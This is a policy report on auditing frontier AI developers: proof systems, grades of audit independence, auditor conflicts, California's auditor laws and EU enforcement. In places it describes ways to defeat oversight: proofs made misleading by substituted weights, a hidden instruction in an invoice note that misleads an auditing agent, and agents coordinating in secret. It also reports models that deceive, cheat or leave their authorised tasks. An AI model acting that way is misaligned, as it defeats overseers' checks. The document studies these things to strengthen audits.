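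### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets an auditor check that a computation was correct without seeing its secret parts or trusting a chip maker. In the version that *NanoZK* (2026) describes, the company first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a short fingerprint that ties the company to those weights. The auditor sends a question, and the company returns the answer with a proof. The auditor then checks the proof against the fingerprint without seeing the weights.

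Such proofs rely on random challenges. Suppose the company claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, W and X, gives Y. The auditor can pick a random list of numbers r and check whether

Y·r = W·(X·r)

The two sides are equal if Y is right and almost certainly differ if it is wrong. Multiplying by a single list is also much less work than recomputing all of Y. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) points out that this check requires the auditor to have W, which the company wants to keep secret. A zero-knowledge proof uses similar challenges, but the company answers them about numbers it has committed to and keeps hidden.

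Checking a proof usually takes seconds or less, but producing one is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews the published systems and reports its own measurements of several. The table gives the largest models for different kinds of computation. Hardware and security settings differ, so the times are not directly comparable.

| Computation | Parameters | Time to prove | Source |
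|---|---|---|---|
| Processing 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 803 seconds | Xia and colleagues' review |
| Processing or generating text | 31 billion | 1 second per 53 tokens | Vendor's figure in the same review |
| One fine-tuning step on 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 327 seconds | Xia and colleagues' measurement |
| Part of a test on 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds | Liang and colleagues |
| 5 of the 163 parts of one computation | 70 billion | 1,259 seconds | Lim and Yong |

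Proving 3,000 test runs of 2,048 tokens each would take one graphics processor about 28 days at the speed in the first row and about 32 hours at the speed in the second. Either might be practical for a yearly audit, but AI agents often produce far more text per task, and the largest commercial models are probably much bigger. Training is harder to prove. For a 7-billion-parameter model, Xia and colleagues found that proving one fine-tuning step took about 11,000 times as long as carrying it out.

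*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a system designed for audits. The company commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so it cannot adjust the model to suit the test. The 131-second figure covers only some of the model's operations.

Lim and Yong's system handled a model with 70 billion parameters by proving only a sample of the computation. The system does not hide the weights, so it is not zero-knowledge. It always checks the first and last parts of the computation, along with three of the other 161 chosen at random. If exactly one of those 161 is false, the chance of catching it is 3/161, or about 2%. Raising this to 95% would take 160 independent audits of the same fault. The auditor has to supply the random choice after the company has committed. Otherwise the company could keep trying new fakes until the sample missed them, and each attempt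 took only 12.5 milliseconds with a small model.

A valid proof can still mislead an auditor about the model. Xia and colleagues cite an attack in which a provider keeps a model's advertised size and structure but chooses weights that make it equivalent to a much smaller model. The proof is valid because the provider did run those weights. Most systems also convert the model to whole-number arithmetic before proving anything about it. In one of Lim and Yong's tests, the converted model and the original agreed on the most likely next token only about 85% of the time, so a proof about the converted model is weak evidence about the original.

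A proof also does not show that the company chose a suitable test or reported every run. An auditor can prevent selective reporting by choosing the questions and requiring a proof for each, but cannot do this for tests the company ran before the audit began.

### Grading an audit's independence

Someone still has to interpret the verified records, and AI agents increasingly do part of that work. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading every such audit on three scales.

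| Grade | Auditor | Underlying AI system | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reviews its own work | Same model, tools and hosting as the audited system | The audited agent's own account |
| 1 | Second team in the same reporting line | Different version of the model, with shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | Separate organisation, paid by the auditee | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed logs, with hashes lodged outside |
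| 3 | Appointed and paid by a third party, with enforceable access | No shared AI components, or fixed-rule checks | Records made in secure hardware or backed by proofs |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades, because someone who wants an undeserved pass needs to defeat only one safeguard. An auditor appointed by a regulator would get 0 for using the audited company's model to read the agent's account of itself. If either side will not disclose which AI system it uses, the second grade cannot exceed 1.

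The protocol has seven steps. The auditor lists the agents and their tools, records who controls and pays each party, and identifies the AI systems on both sides. Next, the auditor grades each important record and tests the audited agent, using a different underlying system. A named person then decides on the opinion and signs it, and the report includes all three grades.

Ghanem and Al-Bander give the example of an agent that matches invoices to orders and deliveries and flags anything suspicious. A supplier hides an instruction in a note, which makes the agent skip a bad invoice. Separately, an employee rewrites the log. If the agent reports on itself, the audit's three scores are all 0, and neither problem is likely to be discovered.

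Suppose an internal audit team uses a second agent from the same model family to check the provider's logs. The scores are 1, 0 and 1, so the overall grade is still 0. The hidden instruction may mislead the second agent too, and the rewritten log looks genuine. If an outside firm instead used another vendor's model, a fixed-rule matching program and records from secure hardware, the scores would be 2, 3 and 3. The rewritten log would fail its hash check, and the same instruction would be less likely to mislead the other vendor's model.

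The argument for using a different AI system can be put in numbers. Suppose the audited agent and the auditing agent each miss a fault with probability p, and their misses have correlation ρ. The chance that both miss it is:

p² + ρ·p(1 − p)

If each agent misses 10% of faults, two agents will both miss the same fault 1% of the time if their errors are independent, about 5% if the correlation is 0.44, and 10% if it is 1, in which case the auditor adds nothing. At a correlation of ρ, n agents are equivalent to only n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander took the figure of 0.44 from a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent judges. At that correlation, no number of agents would be equivalent to more than 2.3 independent ones. The judges in the study rated text, so the figure may not apply to audits.

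Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculated how many faults different audits would catch, but they chose the inputs themselves and measured no real audit. In their calculations, an internal team with strong technology (1, 3, 3) would catch at least 52% of each kind of fault, while an outside firm with middling technology (2, 2, 2) would catch at least 46%, despite its higher overall grade. This is a weakness in the grade and a reason to look at all three scores.

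A record can also have a high evidence grade and still be incomplete, because a signature can be valid even if only part of a page was captured. One verification provider recorded the contents of 3,413 public web addresses and excluded 82 because it might have captured only part of each. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to include whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from and what was left out.

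### AI agents as auditors

Auditing agents can read every record instead of a sample. METR's investigators used AI to read the Hugging Face transcripts, and estimate that they spent about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scales, that investigation would probably score 2 for the auditor but 0 for the underlying system, because the investigators relied on an OpenAI model that was involved in the incident. The evidence would score 1, since it came from logs that OpenAI controlled. The overall grade of 0 would reflect how much the investigation depended on OpenAI's records and model, though it seems harsh for the best outside investigation so far.

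The records an auditing agent reads may also contain text written to manipulate it, and Ghanem and Al-Bander cite research showing that agents can coordinate in secret. An auditor can limit both risks by using simple programs instead of an agent wherever possible. For example, checking that the Safety Committee met before each release only requires comparing dates. For harder questions, such as whether the Committee's reasons were adequate, a person should check a random sample of the agent's conclusions against the original records.

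Few of the stronger safeguards are in routine use. Ghanem and Al-Bander consider zero-knowledge proofs and similar methods unready for the largest models. The EU AI Act will require automatic logs for many high-risk systems from December 2027, but the logs need not be tamper-evident, so grade 1 evidence could satisfy the requirement. Financial auditors already use automated tools widely, but Britain's Financial Reporting Council found that none of the six largest firms formally monitored how the tools affected audit quality.

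## Who should do the auditing, and who checks the auditors?

Someone still has to read even reliable records, decide what they prove and sign the conclusion. In the example, tamper-evident logs would show that customers got the fifth model nine days before its tests ended, but an auditor who wanted next year's contract could call the gap minor.

### The candidates

The companies that signed the White House accord promised to hire outside auditors, and several kinds of organisation want the work. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing safety-testing groups are too close to the leading companies. The table compares the main options.

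| Candidate | Expertise | Independence | Access | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit team | Knows the systems and records | Weak, since its employer wants the release | Best, if the board supports it | To the board; the public rarely sees a report |
| Accounting or consulting firm | Strong on records and controls; has to hire AI specialists | Has professional rules, but wants to keep the client | Whatever the contract or law allows | Licensing boards, lawsuits, reputation |
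| Specialist non-profit | Strong on how models behave; less practised at formal audits | May refuse developers' money, but staff often have friends there | Usually whatever the company grants | Mostly reputation |
| State-designated body | Depends on the state's criteria | Good only if the company doesn't choose and pay it | A law can guarantee it | The state can withdraw the designation |
| Government inspector | Hard to recruit on public salaries | Strong towards the company, weaker towards politicians | Strongest, if a law grants the powers | Courts and legislators |

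An internal team could have noticed on release day that the fifth model's tests were still running, but the team's employer wanted the release. The company can reduce the pressure on the team by letting only the board's outside directors appoint or dismiss the head of internal audit. This helps the board more than the public, which still has to rely on what the company says.

Accounting firms would do well on criteria that involve matching lists and dates, such as whether every released model has a review, but they would struggle to judge whether a biological-weapons test was complete. Consulting firms already do some of this work, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names Accenture as one of its evaluators. A big consulting firm may also sell services built on the same developer's models, which gives it a second reason to stay on good terms with that developer. Experience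 of testing AI for business clients may not transfer. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations concentrate on performance and leave out questions such as how often a model creates software vulnerabilities.

Specialist non-profits such as METR know the most about how frontier models misbehave. METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers, but it has personal ties to them. Curi reports that a lead METR investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR's spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR. The investigators' report was unflattering to OpenAI, so the ties may have made no difference, but outsiders have no good way to check.

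Government inspectors could demand access that private auditors have to request. The federal government seems unlikely to provide inspectors soon, since a White House official told Curi that the companies have the most expertise and need to agree among themselves on what they want. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Rivals have the expertise, but they would benefit from a damning report and from seeing each other's methods.

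The state could designate an accounting firm or a non-profit as an auditor, so the five options overlap. A mixed team would probably be best for the deployment clause. Accountants would trace the models, dates and minutes, specialists would examine the tests, and a public body would choose the team.

### The conflict when the company pays

Suppose a company pays its auditor $1 million a year. The company will probably renew the contract after a clean report, but it may look for another auditor if the report finds a material deviation. Illinois bars fees that depend on the audit's result, but the company can still base its renewal decision on the result without putting that in writing.

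To keep a client, an auditor can choose an easier sample, accept a thin explanation or reclassify the fifth model from "material" to "minor", all without lying. The company can also ask several firms whether they would count a preview as a release, then hire the one whose answer suits it best. Over time, strict auditors lose business to lenient ones, even if every auditor started out honest.

### The Gujarat experiment

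The best evidence on this conflict comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state already required many polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to its regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a different way of choosing and paying auditors.

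The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants for two years. By lottery, 240 plants kept the old system and 233 moved to a new one, which worked as follows:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee, set in advance.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

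Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the dust and soot from chimneys. The repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. The auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, which faulty equipment doesn't easily explain.

The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants under the new one. The payment and checking rules therefore mattered more than who did the audits.

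In a survey after the experiment, plants under the new system also had lower emissions, by 0.21 standard deviations on average across the pollutants measured. This is a modest improvement, since a standard deviation is the typical spread between plants. Most of it came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from accurate reports because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

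For anyone who wants to copy the experiment, its main weakness is that the plants got all the changes together. Random assignment might have achieved little without the repeat measurements, or the repeat measurements might have been enough by themselves.

### How far the result carries over to AI

Auditors in AI face the same conflict of interest, and it may be worse because there are fewer clients. An auditor in Gujarat who lost one plant could look for another among hundreds, but an auditor of frontier developers might lose a large part of its income with one client.

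Repeat checks carry over well to criteria about records. A second auditor can use the same access logs to establish whether customers got the fifth model before its tests ended, and can draw a new sample of test runs and compare the share of deviations. But there is no legal limit or accepted way of measuring the risk that people lose control of an AI system, as there is for chimney dust. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who was one of METR's investigators of the Hugging Face incident, warns that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" may be premature. Companies rarely make structured claims about this risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. If two auditors disagreed about the risk, a regulator couldn't tell which of them was wrong by repeating a measurement.

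Random assignment is also harder when there are only a handful of developers and perhaps as few qualified auditors. If only three teams can do the work and two have close friends at the company, only one suitable team is left to assign. The wrong auditor could also leak secrets worth far more than a factory's emissions data. A developer therefore needs some right to object to an auditor on stated grounds, such as a conflict of interest or poor security, and someone other than the developer should rule on the objection.

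The plants in Gujarat cut pollution because a regulator read the reports and could punish polluters. Making audits of AI companies more honest might change very little if nobody acts on the findings.

Central payment looks like the easiest part to copy, since it needs neither a large pool of auditors nor a perfect measure of risk. Developers could pay into a fund, and a public body could use the money to hire auditors. Anthropic suggested government or pooled funding for evaluators in a June 2026 policy proposal, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California legislators. The fund should come with repeat checks of the auditors' work from the start, because an auditor who doesn't depend on the company can still be careless.

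### California's registry of auditors

California has begun to regulate AI auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). AB 1405 controls who may sell an audit, and SB 813 sets up a way to recognise expert auditors.

Under AB 1405, the state's Government Operations Agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must pay an annual fee, give the agency information that it publishes, and show their registration number in advertisements for covered audits. Each audit report must include a signed and dated statement that the auditor followed the law.

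Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct through the registry. The agency can investigate, remove the auditor and refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors must not stop their own employees from blowing the whistle or retaliate against those who do. This protects, for example, a junior auditor who reports a partner for softening a finding.

The law exempts licensed accountants who meet certain conditions from some of its rules on independence and on reporting to the agency. When the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which must investigate and report back. The exemption saves accountants from answering to two sets of rules, but two auditors doing the same work for the same developer could face different standards of independence.

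An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The enacted law only forbids auditors to seek, negotiate or accept a job with the company while taking part in the audit, so they could apply for one as soon as their work on it ends.

The law does have a general ban on audits by anyone with a relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" their independence or objectivity. This could cover a recent employee, but someone has to judge each case. The dropped rule would have made the person who moved from Anthropic to METR wait a year before doing a covered audit of Anthropic. Under the enacted law, whether that person could do the audit might depend on what job they had held and whether they kept any shares.

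There is a reasonable argument for the looser rule, because people who have recently built frontier models are among the best qualified to audit them, and a year's wait would keep some of them out of a very small field. That argument is weaker for dropping the ban on joining the company afterwards, since the ban wouldn't have prevented anyone from doing an audit. An auditor hoping for a job at the company next month has much the same reason to be lenient as one hoping for another contract, so dropping both the wait and the ban seems a mistake.

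### California's scheme for expert auditors

SB 813 requires the Government Operations Agency to take steps by 1 January 2028 to select and regulate independent verification organizations (IVOs), outside bodies that the state designates as having shown expertise in assessing AI risks. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), working groups will gather advice on standards, procedures and criteria, and the agency will then report their findings to the legislature. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report, starting no sooner than a year after its designation.

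The original bill would have given certification legal force. The attorney general would have designated private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models and applications. If someone sued a developer for injury or property damage caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff rebutted this with evidence.

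In the example, suppose a certifier had approved the fifth model and a customer later used it to damage a hospital's computers. The hospital would have had to overcome the presumption, perhaps by finding out that the tests had ended late. That information would have been in the company's files.

The presumption would have given developers a strong reason to volunteer for certification, but it would also have made lenient certifiers much more valuable to them. A company that chose and paid its certifier could have bought legal protection along with the certificate, and the Gujarat results show how such a market can distort findings. Legislators were right to drop the presumption, at least until the state has a reliable way to check the certifiers.

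A later version would have created a seven-member commission to write two kinds of standards, one for minimum compliance with state law and one for best practice well beyond it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about every field that uses AI, from healthcare to transport. Legislators replaced the commission with the agency and its working groups. This brings in more expertise, but the working groups can only advise, and much now depends on how well the agency chooses among their members' suggestions.

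Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in July that several California bills had proposed independent AI audits, but none that required them had become law. Without the presumption, a developer has less reason to pay for an IVO's opinion. Demand will have to come from customers, later laws or other states. The timing is also awkward, because the first developers could need an audit under Illinois law from January 2028, a year before California's registry has to open.

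Virginia's HB 797 directs the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend legislation. The Transparency Coalition, which has advised state legislators on auditing, expects a licensing bill to come up in early 2027.

A federal scheme could replace these arrangements. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by two members of Congress, would have a federal centre license IVOs, set their conflict-of-interest rules and suspend or revoke their licences. Large developers would have to hire an IVO twice a year. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* notes that the Act would also block state laws on AI model development for three years, but nobody has formally introduced the draft.

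### Evaluators inside the company

An annual audit can find that a model was tested late months after its release, while an evaluator working inside the company might notice the same day. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. These evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank alongside its staff.

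The main argument for embedding evaluators in AI companies is that the companies otherwise choose what evidence evaluators see. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei wrote that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An evaluator who attends meetings and searches internal systems can find things that nobody thought to put in a report, or that somebody left out on purpose.

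Apollo Research adds that many risks depend on the company as much as on the model, for example on whether the company's monitors cover every use and how staff respond to an alarm. Testing the finished model does not reveal these things. Apollo Research has an interest in this argument because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but an outsider would probably need access to the company's systems to check a monitor's coverage.

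In October, Anthropic began such an arrangement with six METR employees, giving them company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. METR will publish its risk assessments, but Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation.

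A California bill would take the choice of evaluator away from the company. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who also wrote AB 1405, introduced AB 1, the *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), on 7 December 2026. The bill would have the state assign embedded evaluators to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. It would also let the state's emergency office order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release, so an evaluator's warning could lead to action within days. The bill is only a proposal, and the federal draft could block parts of it.

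### The danger of cultural capture

Embedded evaluators may come to see the company as its staff do. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays and enjoy it. After that, auditors who criticise the company are criticising their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

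The objection is especially strong in AI, where many evaluators and developers know each other. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

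The point about authority is the strongest. A bank can't remove a supervisor for asking unwelcome questions. Anthropic could end METR's access, though doing so after a critical report would be embarrassing. Having the state assign auditors, as in AB 1, would deal with this problem, but auditors could still become friends with the people they audit.

To help with that, the evaluator's employer could also move people to another company every year, with a few weeks of overlap so that their successors don't start from nothing. It could split the work so that the embedded team collects the evidence and colleagues who have never met the company's staff decide what it shows. If the embedded team called the fifth model's late test minor and their colleagues called it material, the report would include both views.

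Barring embedded auditors from joining the company for 12 months after they leave the audit team would remove one temptation to go easy on it. The company could also agree not to end the arrangement without giving notice and publishing its reasons. A regulator could test for capture directly by giving a fresh team the same evidence and comparing the two teams' findings. If the embedded team were regularly more lenient, it would be time to replace that team.

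These measures have drawbacks. Evaluators who move every year leave just as they know the company well enough to be useful, and outside colleagues may misread a message that anyone working there would understand. Still, embedded evaluators can see things that an annual visitor would miss, so it seems better to embed them and check their conclusions than to keep them out.

### Too few auditors

In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups described the AI auditing field as "virtually non-existent". They said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complex audits. These groups have resisted audit requirements, but the shortage of auditors is real, and it would be worse if an audit team had to mirror the development team, as Chiodo wants.

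A rough estimate is 36 auditors, with six at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord. Rotating them yearly, having outside colleagues review their conclusions and using a second team to repeat checks could easily double or triple that number. The total would still be tiny compared with the accounting workforce, but each auditor needs to understand frontier models, and the developers want to hire the same people.

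Auditors also need good security, because they hold several companies' secrets and may be easier to attack than the companies. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents it considered near-misses. In March, attackers stole a key to its account for publicly available models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, and it has since spent more on security. A new audit firm with ten employees might struggle to do the same.

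Frontier companies' former staff are the obvious source of auditors, so strict employment rules make auditors harder to find. Governments could pay for training and help new organisations get started, as Anthropic has proposed. Teams that mix accountants with technical specialists would help sooner, because an accountant can learn to match access logs with test dates much faster than to judge a biological-weapons test. Auditing software can process more of the records, but people still have to check its conclusions.

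If legislators require many deep audits before there are enough auditors who can do them, companies will probably get quick, shallow audits whose titles make them sound thorough. It would be better to start with the few most advanced developers and add others as the number of auditors grows.

### Checking the auditors

Registration is the simplest form of oversight. The public can see who the auditors are, and the state can revoke an auditor's registration, but registration shows little about the quality of their work. To judge that, someone has to repeat part of the audit.

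In re-performance, a regulator, or a second auditor it appoints, picks some of the auditor's findings at random and repeats the checks from the original evidence. If it repeats a tenth of the findings, it has a 10% chance of catching a single false one, and about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of catching at least one of five. The auditor must not know beforehand which findings the regulator will pick, and must keep its evidence and working papers.

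Re-performance deters a dishonest auditor only if the penalty is large enough. Let p be the chance of exposure, L the loss to the auditor if the regulator exposes a false finding, and G the gain from pleasing the client. Lying doesn't pay if:

p × L > G

Suppose an audit firm could keep a client worth $3 million over three years by reporting a false finding. To deter the firm, the loss it would suffer if exposed has to exceed $30 million if the chance of exposure is 10%, but only $6 million if the chance is 50%. A small audit firm can't pay $30 million, so for such firms frequent checks would work better than enormous fines. Paying auditors centrally also helps, because it reduces what they gain from a false finding.

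Auditors who are liable can owe damages to people who relied on a false report, such as customers who bought the fifth model. In their letter, the trade groups also asked for auditors to face legal consequences for misconduct and negligence. But auditors who fear lawsuits may fill their reports with qualifications, refuse to audit the riskiest developers, or ask the company to cover their losses, which would make them dependent on it again. A fair rule would penalise auditors for ignoring evidence or misstating what they did, but not for reasonable judgements that turned out to be wrong.

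Removal is the last resort. The July version of SB 813 listed grounds for suspending or removing an auditor, including material misstatements in reports, conflicts of interest and inadequate documentation. A regulator can apply most of these without deciding whether a model was safe. For example, if an auditor reports that it had access to every test log, but the company withheld the logs for one model, the auditor has made a misstatement regardless of what those logs contain.

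The Transparency Coalition uses Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's accounts, to show that a single fraud can destroy an auditor. Regulators may hesitate to punish an auditor so severely, since Andersen's collapse left only four very large accounting firms. If there are only three qualified auditors of frontier AI, removing one could leave some developers without an auditor. Regulators therefore need smaller penalties they are willing to use, such as barring the lead auditor for a year or making the firm pay another firm to repeat the audit.

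## What happens after an audit finds a violation?

After the auditor reports the fifth model's late test as a material deviation, the company has to respond to the finding and fix the cause, and someone else has to check that the fix works.

### From finding to closure

The auditor should show the company a draft of the finding and the log entries that support it. If the first "customer" was an outside tester, the access was not a release and the auditor should withdraw the finding. If the company only has an excuse, the auditor should keep the finding and include the excuse in the report. The process could work as follows, though the deadlines are only suggestions.

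| Step | What happens | Who decides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | The auditor sends the company a draft with the evidence. | Auditor | None |
| Reply | The company corrects errors or explains itself. | Auditor, on whether the finding stands | 21 days |
| Corrective action | The company proposes a release system that blocks access until every test has ended. | The board approves the plan; the auditor reports whether it would remove the cause. | 30 days for the plan, 90 more to carry it out |
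| Re-test | The auditor tries to release a dummy model with an unfinished test. | Auditor | 30 days after the change |
| Closure | The auditor records that the fix worked, with the evidence. | Auditor, or the regulator if the company broke a law | On passing the re-test |
| Escalation | The company missed a deadline or failed the re-test. | Board, then regulator, then court | Automatic |

By the time of the audit, the fifth model's test is complete, so there may be nothing left to repair in that model. But the release system that allowed the violation is still in place, and the same thing could happen with the sixth model. A plan that only promises to "remind staff of the policy" should therefore worry the auditor. The auditor shouldn't design a better plan, however, because they would then be re-testing their own idea a few months later.

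A dummy release is a better re-test than waiting for the next real one. A company that releases five models a year might still go months without a release, and a single on-time release could be luck.

Violations by the model itself are harder to re-test. If a model left its authorised task in 4% of runs, the company can train it to pass the scenarios it failed, but it may still misbehave in others. The auditor needs scenarios the company has not seen, and enough of them to support the violation rate the company now claims.

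Deadlines will sometimes slip for good reasons, so the board could grant one extension in writing, but the project manager who is late should not be able to grant it. If the extended deadline is also missed, escalation should be automatic, since an auditor who hopes to keep the client will be tempted to wait another month.

### When a plan is too slow

If the auditor had discovered the problem three days after release instead of months later, customers would be using a model whose dangerous capabilities nobody had finished measuring. A 90-day plan would be far too slow, and the company should suspend access until the test ends. A year later, with a finished test showing low risk, a suspension would achieve nothing and a plan would be enough.

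The seriousness of the violation therefore matters less than what could happen before the deadline. An immediate stop seems right if any of these is true:

- Severe and irreversible harm could occur before the company finishes the repair.
- An attack, leak or escape by an AI agent is still going on.
- The company cannot tell which models or users the problem affects.
- Someone falsified the safety records, so nobody can rely on the company's account of the risk.

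A company can sometimes stop a violation by restricting only part of what a model does. If a hospital depends on the fifth model for its appointment system, the company could block questions about biology and leave the rest running. If the problem is an agent that breaks into other computers, cutting off its internet access may be enough.

The company should name in advance a person who can order a stop at any hour, and that person's bonus should not depend on the release. Restarting should be harder than stopping and should require the evidence that the audit found missing. Auditors normally cannot order a stop themselves, so their contract should let them contact the board, and the regulator if the public is in danger, without waiting for the final report.

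### A model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI went through part of this loop in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). These tests examine whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

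In November OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. That month the company also wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

This is good evidence that an internal test can stop a release at a company under heavy pressure to ship. It is weaker evidence that the rest of the process worked, because OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests, and decided both that the model had failed and that its successor could be released. An outside auditor could have established whether GPT-6.2 Astra passed the same tests with the same pass mark. Gray Swan later found a cheating rate of 0.8%, which is encouraging but comes from different tests.

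No outsider forced the decision, and OpenAI could have made the opposite one. European law gives outsiders more of a role.

### The loop in the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". For either of the last two, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timeframe for them.

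The platform then has one month to adopt an audit implementation report, which sets out what it will do about each recommendation. If it rejects a recommendation, it must give its reasons and describe any alternative measures. The European Commission and a national regulator receive the reports, and the platform must publish them, with confidential parts removed, within three months of receiving the audit report. In Illinois, the company in the example could ignore the auditor's recommendations without saying why.

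The procedure has a gap after the reply. Nobody has to approve the implementation report, and the re-test is normally the next annual audit, which a different firm may carry out with different methods.

Platforms published the first round of audits in November 2024, and several of the largest had received negative opinions. These may be less serious than they sound, because under the Commission's rules for these audits, a negative conclusion on a single duty makes the overall opinion negative. The conclusions on individual duties are more useful, since the overall opinion is the same whether a platform failed one duty or twenty.

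It is hard to credit the audits with the enforcement that followed. The Commission issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, fining the social network X €120 million for deceptive "verified" checkmarks, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. It opened that case in December 2023 and published its preliminary findings in July 2024, before the first audit reports were due. Audits may have helped officials in other cases without the public knowing, but the Commission still has to prove an infringement, because a negative audit opinion does not establish one.

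The X decision shows a more complete follow-up process. X got 60 working days to tell the Commission how it would fix the checkmarks, and 90 to submit an action plan for the archive and data access. Under the Act, such a plan must include an independent audit of whether the other measures work. A board of national regulators has a month to give its opinion on the plan, and the Commission then has another month to accept or reject it. The ordinary annual procedure lacks this outside approval and follow-up audit. But the case took almost two years to reach that stage, and a frontier AI company can release and retire several models in that time.

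### The AI Act's four powers

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission's AI Office investigates general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Act does not require annual outside audits of these models. Their developers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

| Article | Power | How the Commission could use it on the fifth model |
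|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Ask for the release date, test logs and minutes |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, including through outside experts | Run its own biological-weapons test |
| 93 | Request measures, up to withdrawal or recall | Have the company add safeguards or take the model off the market |
| 101 | Impose a fine | Penalise the breach, or a false answer about it |

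*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, guidance from the European Commission, describes technical talks with developers as the "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where talks are not sufficient. Talks are quick, and engineers may speak more freely in them. But they are also private, so a customer can't tell whether a developer has been arguing with the AI Office for a year about a serious defect.

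The European Commission doesn't always have to use its four powers in order. Under *Article 93*, it can require a developer to meet its documentation and copyright duties without testing a model first. To require safeguards against a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger such as help with biological weapons, it first needs an evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern". This protects companies from orders based on rumour, but it means the AI Office's ability to test models limits what the Commission can demand.

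A company can also be fined without breaking a safety rule. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), refusing an information request is punishable on its own, and so is giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. This gives a company a reason to include all its models when the Commission asks for a list.

### Procedure, from access to closure

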